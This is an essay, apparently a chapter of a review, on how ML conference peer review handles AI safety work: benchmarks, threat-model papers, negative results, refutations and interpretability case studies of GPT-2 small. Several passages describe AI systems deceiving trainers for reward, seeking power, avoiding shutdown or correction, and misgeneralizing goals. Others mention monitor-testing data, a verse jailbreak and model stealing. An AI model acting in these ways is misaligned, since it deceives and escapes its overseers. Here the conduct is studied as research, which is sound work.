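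Authors writing for reviewers with little time would probably produce several of these features, but most of them also have a simpler explanation.

The focus on known risks is the easiest to explain without pointing to reviewers' influence, because nobody can write test questions about a failure that nobody has thought of. Reviewers might make the imbalance somewhat worse, since searching for new failures often means giving each system different prompts, which makes scores harder to compare. But the difficulty of testing for unknown failures could by itself account for most of the gap between 170 and two.

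Fixed questions and single exchanges take less time and money to test than long-term use. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares an older reading comprehension test, which ran on a laptop within a few hours, with HELM, a large suite of tests from Stanford. Running HELM once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialized chips for the open ones. Studies that follow people using a system for months would also need participants and time. The paper reports that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people and systems interact. In their work on MACHIAVELLI, Mujtaba and colleagues used ten of the 30 test games and excluded the longest ones because each agent needed several hours of training per game.

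Researchers probably favor pass rates over severity grades because pass rates are easier to produce and to review. A program can mark an answer as harmful or harmless without human help, and a reviewer can compare two percentages immediately. Someone who grades severity has to argue that one harm is worse than another, and by how much. Of the 36 benchmarks that graded severity, 22 relied on the judgement of their authors or a language model, or gave no reason for their grades. A reviewer could object to such a scale more easily than to a refusal rate. That would give authors a reason to avoid grading severity, although nobody seems to have checked whether graded benchmarks get worse reviews.

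Few authors report confidence intervals for their scores, and the effort involved can't explain why. The calculation for the student's table takes one line and needs no new experiments. The 445 benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review had all passed peer review at major conferences, yet 84% of them had neither uncertainty estimates nor statistical tests. Reviewers often ask for more experiments, but they evidently did not insist on these. The omission is not specific to safety, since most of those benchmarks test other things. It may be a habit that authors and reviewers share, which a conference could change by adding a line to its review form.

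The best evidence on the role of reviewers would come from comparing accepted benchmarks with ones written by people who never intended to submit them. Bean and colleagues excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Yu and colleagues included preprints and say that the main patterns appeared consistent across publication venues. This is only weak evidence against peer review being the sole cause, because researchers write many preprints for the same conferences. These reviews were also not designed to show how much peer-review norms contributed to the wider shift towards benchmarks.

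### Building on other people's numbers

Supporters can accept most of this criticism and still prefer a flawed test to none. They mainly argue that comparable scores help researchers who don't know each other build on one another's work. Weidinger and colleagues think benchmarks are a poor guide to how products behave in use, but they agree that benchmarks have succeeded in getting researchers to pursue shared directions.

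For example, MACHIAVELLI let two later groups start work without first settling what power-seeking is, which might have taken them longer than their experiments. Mujtaba and colleagues at Kitware, a software company in New York State, had funding from the US military. They took the games, the labels and the trained artificial conscience from the original project, so they could start from their own idea. *BELLS* used the same games to produce material for testing whether a monitoring system can recognize bad behaviour. It had language models play them, with instructions to act ethically in half of the 200 recorded games and unethically in the other half, and then removed the instructions from the records.

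The numbers are less comparable in practice than in theory. Mujtaba and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the open model LLaMA 2, so that others could repeat their experiments, and used only a third of the test games. Readers therefore cannot measure the field's progress by comparing these results directly with those from 2023. Mujtaba and colleagues had to rerun the older methods themselves, as careful researchers usually do.

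Researchers also build on work that has no numbers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* revises and expands a list that Amodei, Olah and colleagues published in 2016. In the five years between the two, some of the original problems had become clearer and new ones had appeared. Hendrycks and colleagues could extend the list without a shared dataset, but they had no score to show that their version was better, so a reviewer would have had to read both lists and decide.

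## Threat models, arguments and negative results that fit the review form badly

Researchers cannot turn every safety concern into a dataset and a metric. Some argue that a danger exists, and others report that a promising technique failed or that a well-known paper is wrong. Reviewers judge this work with much the same form they use for a new training method, and look for originality, thorough experiments and results that others can reproduce.

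Nobody appears to have counted rejected safety papers by type, so it is unclear how often the review form hinders such papers. The papers with a traceable history are mostly famous ones, which makes them a biased sample. A threat model paper that was rejected and then abandoned has probably been forgotten. ICLR would be the best place to do a count because it also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. But a low acceptance rate for conceptual arguments could mean that people submit weak ones, and a count would miss work that researchers never submitted because they expected a rejection.

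### Arguments about future systems

The main obstacle for conceptual arguments and threat models is the demand for evidence. In August 2022 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, posted *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many safety researchers read. The report was written for readers who knew machine learning and restated older arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at a wide range of important tasks. Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann turned it into a paper and submitted it to ICML 2023.

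Their argument starts from the fact that developers train AI systems with rewards that only roughly match what they want. A capable system may therefore learn to deceive people wherever deception earns more reward. In an earlier, similar case, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Systems can also form internal goals that carry over to situations they never met in training, much as a model trained to follow instructions in English also followed them in French. Finally, power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system with far-reaching goals would have a reason to seek them.

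The reviewers reportedly liked the paper, but the chair rejected it. A hostile forum thread, *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper, whines on twitter*, preserves the complaint Ngo made on Twitter. By Ngo's account, ICML said that it allowed position papers but that this one's main concerns were too "speculative", and that the paper was "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". The thread also quotes ICML's criteria, under which reviewers judged results on how objectively established they were "and/or" on their potential impact. Read literally, these criteria would have let ICML accept the paper for its potential impact alone.

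ICLR accepted *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) for its 2024 conference. In the published abstract, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann call it a position paper and use more cautious wording than Ngo had in the forum report. Ngo had warned there that without substantial action, AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that people would find very undesirable. In the ICLR abstract, they write that AGI systems "could learn" to act deceptively. They also leave out a sentence, mocked in the hostile thread, about misaligned AGIs irreversibly undermining human control over the world. It is unclear from the abstracts alone whether reviewers asked for these changes. In a later revision, they added more direct experimental evidence that other researchers had published by early 2025.

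The different decisions are weak evidence, because two committees often disagreed about the same paper in the NeurIPS experiments.

ICML's objection was partly fair. The early steps of the argument are well supported, but there is little evidence that future systems will have goals broad enough to threaten civilization. Ngo and colleagues support that claim with an analogy to human evolution. People evolved to seek the approval of their neighbours, and some of them now want worldwide fame. But humans are a single species, and many people have no such ambition. Someone who wants to provide for a family needs only some money, and an AI system with modest goals might likewise want only modest resources. A reviewer could reasonably have told the authors to defend this step or weaken the conclusion.

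Rejecting the paper for lack of experiments is harder to justify, because nobody can run experiments on systems that do not exist. Reviewers can still check whether each step of the argument follows, whether the evidence for it is relevant, and what observation would count against it. This may require training in philosophy or security instead of machine learning. *An alignment journal*, written by the founders of a planned journal for alignment research, says that machine learning conferences recruit reviewers from a restricted, rushed and weakly motivated pool.

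Threat models get through review more easily when the threat already exists. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) won ICML's Outstanding Position Paper Award in 2026. It describes how a government or company could use alignment methods to control what people read, by filtering training data, choosing whose preferences a model learns, or blocking answers. It points out that governments and private operators already use such tools, so reviewers had existing uses to check. ICML also had a separate track for position papers by then.

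A paper that combines an argument with a technique can still be hard to place. NeurIPS reported that its 2025 position track had received many "semi-technical" papers, which argued that the field should adopt the technique they presented and offered benchmark results as evidence. The chairs rejected these without review because they belonged in the technical track. An author who responds to a complaint like ICML's by adding a method could therefore end up competing for good scores again.

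### Power-seeking as a theorem

Safety researchers can also make an argument easier to review by proving part of it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of the idea that AI systems tend to seek power whatever their goals are. The proof applies to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards.

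Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. If it takes the left door, it is switched off for good. The right door leads to three other states, and the agent can choose any of them and stay there forever. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the best outcome is behind the right door. So for three quarters of the rankings, an agent that makes the best choice avoids being switched off, even though survival is not itself one of the outcomes ranked. Turner and colleagues showed that the same reasoning works wherever an environment has the right symmetries, roughly because the rewards of the few outcomes on one side can be swapped with those of some outcomes on the other.

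"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" satisfied the demand for objectively established results, because a reviewer can check a proof. NeurIPS made it a spotlight, a distinction for a small share of accepted papers. The proof's relevance to real AI systems is much less certain. It counts every reward function equally, but developers do not pick reward functions at random. It also concerns optimal agents, while training produces agents that are good at their tasks but not optimal.

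The paper's claims were much weaker by the time it reached NeurIPS. Turner posted the first preprint in December 2019 and the seventh version on 1 June 2021. An early version offered a theorem as proof that farsighted optimal agents usually acquire resources. A later one presented this only as a conjecture and warned that the results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Turner had also claimed without qualification in a forum post that optimal policies tend to seek power. *2019 review rewrite* explained that this claim was partly based on a misinterpreted result. These changes seem to predate the NeurIPS reviews, which authors received in summer 2021. Critics on the forums were still not satisfied, and one argued that nobody should cite the paper as a formal proof of a core alignment argument.

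Turner eventually became one of the harshest critics of this power-seeking research. In May 2023 he added a note to an earlier post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main objection was that it treated rewards unrealistically, because rewards shape a network during training but the trained network need not try to obtain them. Looking back on his doctorate, Turner wrote that he had worried too much about being defensible and had stuck to comfortable problems with clear boundaries because proving new theorems felt good. He thought he should have stopped working on power-seeking much earlier.

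Turner blamed himself for this, not the conferences. But his experience shows a weakness in the reviewing criteria, because a correct theorem about an unrealistic model can do better with reviewers than an uncertain argument about a realistic one. A follow-up paper, which dropped the assumption that agents are optimal, was accepted at NeurIPS 2022 as a poster, without the spotlight the earlier paper had received. Turner thought the follow-up was a better way to explain the concern to other machine learning researchers.

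### From *Risks from Learned Optimization* to a coin in a video game

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), an influential conceptual paper in AI safety, argued that training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. During training, that goal could lead to the same behaviour as the goal its developers intended, so nobody would notice the difference until circumstances changed. A sufficiently capable system might even behave well on purpose during training to keep its developers from correcting it.

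The work came out as a preprint and a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal or conference proceedings since. There is no public sign that it was ever submitted to one, so we can't conclude that reviewers would have rejected it. The case does show that a conceptual argument could shape the field without a conference's approval.

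Two years later, another group, Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), tested part of the idea in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play a video game in which it avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level, so it had kept its abilities but pursued the wrong goal. The researchers found similar failures in other simple games. They made the failure in the coin game less frequent by placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels.

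The paper changed noticeably on its way to publication:

| Date | Version | What the abstract offers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Preprint, first called *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | First demonstrations and a partial account of the causes |
| July 2021 | Listed in ICML's programme under the same title | The same |
| July 2022 | ICML main-track spotlight, under the new title | On ICML's website, the same |
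| July 2022 | Text of the ICML paper | Also a formal distinction between failures of ability and failures of goals |

The 2021 listing, by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, was presumably for a workshop. The mismatch in 2022 suggests the authors added the formal definition, or at least began to emphasize it, after submitting the paper. Reviewers may have asked for it, but ICML did not publish its reviews that year.

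When the researchers announced the project, they expected many people in the safety community to find the results obvious. ICML evidently considered them new enough for a spotlight. Both views make sense, because safety researchers had been discussing the possibility for years but nobody had demonstrated it in this form. Reviewers are right to ask what a paper adds to earlier work, but they shouldn't dismiss the first experiment on a familiar idea as unoriginal.

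However, the experiment covers only the simplest part of the 2019 argument. The agent in the coin game had no model of its own training, so it could not have behaved well to avoid correction. Someone who read only the ICML paper would find out that agents can learn the wrong goal, but not why this might be hard to detect in a capable system.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

Reviewers tend to object that a negative result doesn't improve on a baseline, or that the authors might have succeeded if they had tried harder. A report from Google DeepMind shows what is needed to answer the second objection.

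The company has a team for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs, by examining its internal parts. Much of the team's work had been on sparse autoencoders. At each step, a language model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, x, which people cannot interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates this list as a sum

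x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the current text. There are thousands of patterns, but training keeps nearly all strengths at zero for any given text. Researchers hoped that each pattern would correspond to a concept, such as French or a request for help with a crime.

In March 2025 the team posted *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of recognizing harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar requests. Detectors that used a single pattern from the autoencoder could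 not fit the training data. Detectors that used around twenty patterns did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones.

The team then tested whether the training data explained the gap. The autoencoders had been trained on general text, so the team trained new ones on chatbot conversations, which closed about half of the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's approximation of x rather than x itself. This probe did worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded useful information. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it found them helpful for spotting flaws in datasets.

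One task cannot show whether a technique is useful in general. The result was still valuable because many groups were investing in sparse autoencoders and could now reconsider their plans. The team published the report on the Alignment Forum and its own blog rather than at a conference, which doesn't mean that reviewers had rejected it. The researchers had secure jobs and a reason to share the news quickly.

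ICML did accept a similar result in 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, including two members of the DeepMind team, tested sparse autoencoders on more than 100 classification datasets and found no consistent advantage over simpler baselines. Reviewers can evidently appreciate a negative result about a popular technique when it rests on large-scale tests, but a doctoral student whose own unknown idea has failed would have a much harder time publishing it.

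Reviewers should often reject that student's paper. Suppose a model trained with a second scheme refuses 88.9% of the 1,000 dangerous requests and one trained with Method A refuses 88.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.3 to 3.3 points, so the student cannot claim that the scheme doesn't work. It might raise the refusal rate by three points, or it might lower it. A useful negative result has to rule out an improvement that people would care about and show that the method was given a fair chance. Melis and colleagues applied the same standard to old baselines. A request for more experiments is more reasonable here than for most papers.

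### Refutations and replications

Papers that correct or repeat earlier work mostly fail on originality. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, collected disputes over prominent papers:

| Published claim | Objection | Where the objection appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Training on condensed data protects privacy (ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper) | It protects privacy no better than a naive baseline, and a proof assumes more than it shows | Preprint |
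| A new way to train without choosing a learning rate (ICML 2023 Outstanding Paper) | The core idea was eight years old | Blog post |
| An optimizer beats the usual one | The researchers had tuned the usual one badly | Twitter |
| Networks trained to navigate develop brain-like representations (*Nature* and two NeurIPS spotlights) | The researchers had built these in through subtle design choices | Conference paper |

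The researcher who found the badly tuned optimizer said publicly that the field would not value a paper about it, and never wrote one. Schaeffer and colleagues also point to a critique of a famous paper on adversarial attacks, published in the online journal *Distill*. The critique has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticizes.

Unlike journals, the big conferences have no editors who can attach a correction to a paper or force its authors to retract it. ICLR lets anyone comment publicly during review, but Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that this achieves much. In one case, Schaeffer commented that a submission had suppressed contradictory evidence. The area chair rejected the paper but was overruled, and the paper was accepted as a spotlight. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that such stories probably have two sides. They rely on anecdotes because there is little peer-reviewed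 research on what happens to critiques.

Some critiques have won awards, which complicates their case. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences against adversarial attacks that ICLR had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partially, and won a best paper award at ICML. Schaeffer himself won an award at NeurIPS 2023 for arguing that sudden jumps in language models' abilities are largely a product of how researchers measure them. Both papers offered a general lesson as well as a correction. The 2018 paper explained why a family of defences only appears to work and how to recognize them.

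A critique without such a lesson may be just as important to anyone who relies on the original paper. If one of those defences protected a real product, its users would want to know that it was broken, even if the attack was unoriginal. Reviewers can sensibly use originality to choose which new methods deserve attention, but it is a poor test of whether to correct the record. Requiring originality makes more sense for replications of minor papers, which could otherwise fill a conference's whole programme. Reviewers should also be strict about the evidence in a critique, because a mistaken one can damage someone's reputation.

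### Closed and withdrawn models

Reviewers want to know that others could repeat an experiment. Repeating it is difficult if it used a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through the servers of the company that owns it, because the company may change the model without notice or withdraw it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a code-writing model that many published papers relied on, and restored access for researchers only after protests.

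Whether this is a good reason to reject a paper depends on what the paper claims. Suppose the student discovers that a closed chatbot answers dangerous requests if they are written in verse. Complete transcripts are enough to show that this happened. To claim that it happens 40% of the time, the student would also have to publish the prompts, dates, model version and grading rules, so that others could at least check the calculation and repeat the test while the model is available. To claim that a particular stage of training caused the weakness, the student would need access that only the company has, and a reviewer would be right to reject the claim without it.

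If reviewers insist on open models for every claim, researchers will study weaker systems, as Mujtaba and colleagues did when they replaced GPT-4 with LLaMA 2. This does little harm when a paper proposes a general method. It makes less sense when a paper studies how a widely used product behaves, because results from another model can't substitute for results from that product. Reviewers also object to studies of one model on the grounds that the findings may not apply to others.

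### Findings too dangerous to publish in full

Authors sometimes withhold details because anyone who could reproduce the finding could also misuse it. Computer security researchers have long dealt with this by telling the affected company first and publishing after it has fixed the problem. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows how to extract part of a commercial model by sending it ordinary queries. Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies and waited for them to add defences before publishing. The paper gives the internal size of two older OpenAI models but withholds that of GPT-3.5 Turbo. ICML still gave it a best paper award, so reviewers can accept a gap when the rest of the paper lets them check the method.

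This works less well for biological or chemical weapons, because a software update can't fix the problem. Researchers can publish a safer substitute instead. WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions about topics close to the dangerous ones, with the most sensitive material removed. Reviewers could inspect the questions, and other researchers could compete on removing such knowledge from models. But a model with a low score may still have dangerous knowledge that the benchmark omits, and a high score doesn't establish that a model could help someone build a weapon.

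A team could also show the full details to reviewers in confidence. Conferences are badly equipped for this, since they recruit thousands of volunteers without security checks, and the leak at ICLR 2026 showed that OpenReview cannot guarantee secrecy. But reviewers have good reason to refuse a paper whose central claim they cannot check. Without the details, outsiders could not tell whether a company had exaggerated a danger to make its model look powerful or played one down to make it look safe.

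## Interpretability studies of a single model and the demand for generality

The objection that findings about one model may not apply to others affects mechanistic interpretability more than most kinds of safety research. Many of its papers are case studies in which researchers find the parts of one trained network that produce a behaviour, work out what each part does, and test their explanation by interfering with those parts. Much of this work is manual, and studying a second model can mean repeating most of it.

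### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary" because John is the one giving. They generated the sentences from 15 templates by filling in random names, places and objects.

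A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The larger the gap between two words' logits, the more probability the model assigns to the higher-scoring word relative to the other. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

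GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of them do most of this task. They called these heads a circuit, and its main steps are simple:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared and record where.
2. Other heads use that information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it into the answer.

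The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the answer with a technique they named path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's contribution with what the same head produces for a sentence about three unrelated people, which contains no information about which name is repeated. If the logit difference drops, the head must have been supplying some of that information. Replacing any of the three name movers, which are heads near the end of the network, caused a large drop. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence the name movers, and so on back to the start of the sentence.

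### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the whole explanation against three criteria. They knocked out attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences about three unrelated people.

| Criterion | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Knocked out every head outside the circuit | 87% of the logit difference remained |
| Completeness | Knocked out the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model, and compared the two | Small gaps for random choices of heads, but gaps of up to 3.09 when they searched for the worst choices |
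| Minimality | Checked whether each head matters once certain others are missing | Each changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original size |

A circuit can be very faithful and still omit much of what the model does, so the 87% is less impressive than it looks. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out several groups of heads they knew to be involved. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away.

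They had already found one reason for this. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. The failed completeness test suggests that more such surprises remain. The researchers also left out the layers between the attention heads, which the model needs to do the task. One of the researchers later applied a stricter test, which swaps in activity from other sentences wherever this should make no difference if the explanation is correct. About half of the logit difference survived this test, and only 22% survived a more demanding version.

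The explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, and the model then assigned a higher probability to the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. The researchers admitted that somebody could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

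### Adding numbers on a circle

A smaller network allowed a more complete explanation. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 113, so the count returns to 0 at 113, as a clock's does at 12, and 70 plus 60 is 17. Their main network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorized those but failed on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly started getting them right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

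Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. To score a candidate answer c for the sum a + b, it computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five values of k and combines the results. Each cosine is largest when c is the right answer. A single cosine is also nearly as large for some wrong answers, but those differ from one k to the next, so the right answer has the clearest lead once the network combines all five.

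The evidence for this is unusually strong. Removing any one of the five waves from the output made the network noticeably worse, while keeping only the five waves cut its loss, a measure of error, by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues could then follow the five waves back through training. The network built up this method gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its results on unseen sums hardly changed. Those results jumped afterwards, as the network shed the memorized answers. Tracking such hidden progress matters for safety because researchers worry that dangerous abilities might appear without warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely. It adds that they typically have to understand the finished mechanism before they can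 look for it earlier in training, which means the technique has so far been better at explaining jumps than at predicting them.

### What ICLR's reviewers objected to

ICLR accepted both papers for its 2023 conference and selected the one by Nanda and colleagues for an oral presentation. Steinhardt, Lipton's fellow critic, co-authored both.

ICLR's decision on the GPT-2 paper listed two major concerns: a thin discussion of limitations, and several overstated or poorly supported claims. ICLR asked the authors to discuss the limitations more critically and to tone down or justify their claims. The decision did not list the number of models as a major concern, although an individual reviewer may have raised it.

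One critical reviewer noticed that the paper described the task as completing the sentence with "Mary" but measured only whether "Mary" ranked above "John". The model gives the right name an average probability of 49%, so other words can easily rank first. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it counts only the model's first choice.

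The same reviewer questioned the use of averages. Suppose the full model's logit differences for two sentences are 3 and 4, and the circuit's are 6 and 1. Both average 3.5, so the circuit seems to match the model perfectly, although it is off by 3 on each sentence. A researcher who helped with the authors' replies agreed with these criticisms and thought better of peer review afterward.

The abstract on ICLR's page for *Interpretability in the Wild* mentions 28 heads and a task that "requires logical reasoning", while the preprint has 26 heads and does not mention logical reasoning. The authors may have made these other changes without prompting from reviewers, since the preprint dates from November 2022, about when ICLR's authors first saw their reviews.

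The paper on modular addition contained more checks on other models. Lawrence Chan tested small networks with different random starting points, designs, prime numbers and training settings, and found the results broadly consistent. Neel Nanda discussed the review process in a comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), the forum report that preceded the paper. He thought the review process had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better, mostly thanks to Chan, but had pushed some of the more interesting speculation into an appendix. He did not say whether reviewers had asked for the additional networks.

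Two accepted papers cannot show how often reviewers reject studies of one model, but a change of title suggests that some authors feel pressure to generalize. *Copy Suppression* first appeared with the subtitle "Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" and began with a single head in GPT-2 small. In the version published by a language-technology workshop, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) replaced "an Attention Head" with "a Motif in Language Model Attention Heads". There is no public sign that a conference had rejected the earlier version, and the authors may have decided that the mechanism was more interesting than the head.

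Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* gives a clearer example of the pressure. Nanda and his co-authors showed that a single direction in a chatbot's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests, but they also had to explain how their paper improved on earlier attempts. One improvement Nanda cites is that they had tested more models.

### What one model can establish

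Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with individual patients. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, long known only as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could not form lasting memories of facts or events, but with practice he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, even though he did not remember practising. One patient was enough to refute the idea that memory is a single ability. But he had lost several structures at once, so researchers needed animal experiments and patients with smaller injuries to find out which structures mattered.

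Whether reviewers should ask for more models likewise depends on the claim:

| Claim | Is one model enough? |
|---|---|
| A network can add by rotating around a circle | Yes, if the analysis is sound |
| A sudden jump in test results always means a sudden change inside the network | Yes, to refute it |
| Most language models choose names as GPT-2 small does | No |
| Larger models use the same mechanism | No, this needs several sizes |
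| This particular chatbot has a certain flaw | Yes, but it has to be that chatbot |

Nanda makes a similar distinction in his writing advice. One trustworthy example is enough to prove that something exists, and he cites the attention heads in GPT-2 small that take over when others are missing. A claim that something generally happens needs evidence from many contexts.

Authors often make both kinds of claim. The title of the GPT-2 paper mentions only a circuit in GPT-2 small, but its abstract also presents the work as evidence that researchers could understand large models in this way. A reviewer could fairly ask for results from a larger model to support that second claim. The authors looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and found heads with more complicated behaviour. They had also chosen their task because they expected to be able to explain it, and called this "streetlight interpretability",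 after the habit of searching where the light is good. Success on such a task is weak evidence about behaviours that are harder to isolate, even if it is repeated on many models.

Adding one or two models does little to show that a mechanism is common. Suppose a researcher picks n models at random and finds the mechanism in all of them. If a share p of all models has it, the chance of this result is pⁿ. The smallest share that would still produce the result at least 5% of the time is

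p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Models examined, all with the mechanism | Smallest plausible share of all models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

A mechanism found in three models could still be absent from most models. Researchers do not choose models at random, and models from one developer often share a design and training data, so testing three of them may provide little more evidence of generality than testing one. A reviewer who wants such evidence should ask for a test on a model that differs as much as possible from the original, which could be more informative than tests on several similar models.

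The comparison with H.M. is imperfect. People's brains have much the same anatomy, so one brain is a better guide to other brains than one network is to networks of a different design. But researchers can copy a network and damage each copy differently, which gives them far better evidence about one network than they can get about one brain.

An explanation can be wrong even for the model it describes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's own criteria lead to a unique explanation of a given behaviour. They listed every candidate explanation for some very small networks and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. If that also happens in large models, a reviewer may learn more by asking for a test that separates rival explanations of one model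 than by asking for a second model.

### Whether mechanisms recur in other models

Several findings that began in small models have held up in others. An induction head, for example, continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and then "Mary" again, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Smith" next. Nanda recalled on the podcast AXRP that he and his colleagues at Anthropic first found these heads in two-layer networks, and then in every transformer (the usual design for language models) they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters.

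Other models also compensate for removed heads, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from models of several families and sizes, using general text instead of sentences about names. Other parts of the models compensated only partially, and to very different degrees from one prompt to the next.

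The most direct test of the name circuit is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024), which followed the circuits for this and other simple tasks during training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads sometimes changed, even late in training, but the overall algorithm for choosing the name stayed the same. Larger models used more components, and their circuits tended to be more stable. Tigges and colleagues concluded that studies of small models can be informative about larger ones. But all their models came from the Pythia family, which has one basic design and one collection of training text, so the result is weaker evidence about models from other developers.

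*Towards Universality* (2025) compared transformers with Mamba, an architecture without attention heads. Most of the internal features it extracted from the two were similar, and Mamba had its own version of the induction mechanism.

The circular method of adding numbers turned out to be less universal than it had seemed. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), one of the follow-ups Nanda lists, made small changes to the design and training of such networks, and some of them learned a clearly different algorithm for the same sums. Chan's checks had not revealed this algorithm, although they covered other random starts, depths and prime numbers. This is a good argument for the reviewers' demand, since even a careful set of variations can miss a different algorithm that another small change would produce.

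"The same mechanism" also means different things across these results. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Trott distinguishes several senses. Parts of two models might do the same job, emerge at the same stage of training, sit in the same place or connect to other parts in the same way. Trott compared heads that attend to the previous word across Pythia models trained from different random starts. The heads developed at very similar points in training, but their positions matched less well. A claim about what a head does may therefore hold in another model even if the head is in a different place.

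Some researchers now build such checks into their studies. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how attention heads help a 14-million-parameter Pythia model interpret ambiguous words. It repeated the experiments on versions of the model trained from other random seeds, then repeated the full analysis on a 410-million-parameter model. Researchers can do this fairly cheaply because Pythia's developers, unlike most commercial developers, published versions of each model from many points in training.

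### Natural science or a leaderboard

Chris Olah and colleagues defended close study of single networks in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay in *Distill*. They compared interpretability to biology soon after the invention of the microscope, when careful description was a contribution in itself. They thought the field should be judged as a natural science, by whether its claims are testable, and not mainly by scores or by what users think of an explanation. A claim about a small circuit is testable because it predicts what will happen when somebody edits the network. Olah and colleagues worked mostly on one image-recognition network, but they also suggested that similar circuits form in different networks, a claim they labelled speculative.

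By this standard, the failed completeness test is a reason to value the GPT-2 paper, because Wang and colleagues stated their explanation precisely enough to find out where it fell short. They compare their study to research on model organisms, species such as fruit flies that biologists study in detail to learn about life in general. But fruit flies are useful partly because biologists have confirmed many of the findings in other species, so the comparison also supports later tests across models.

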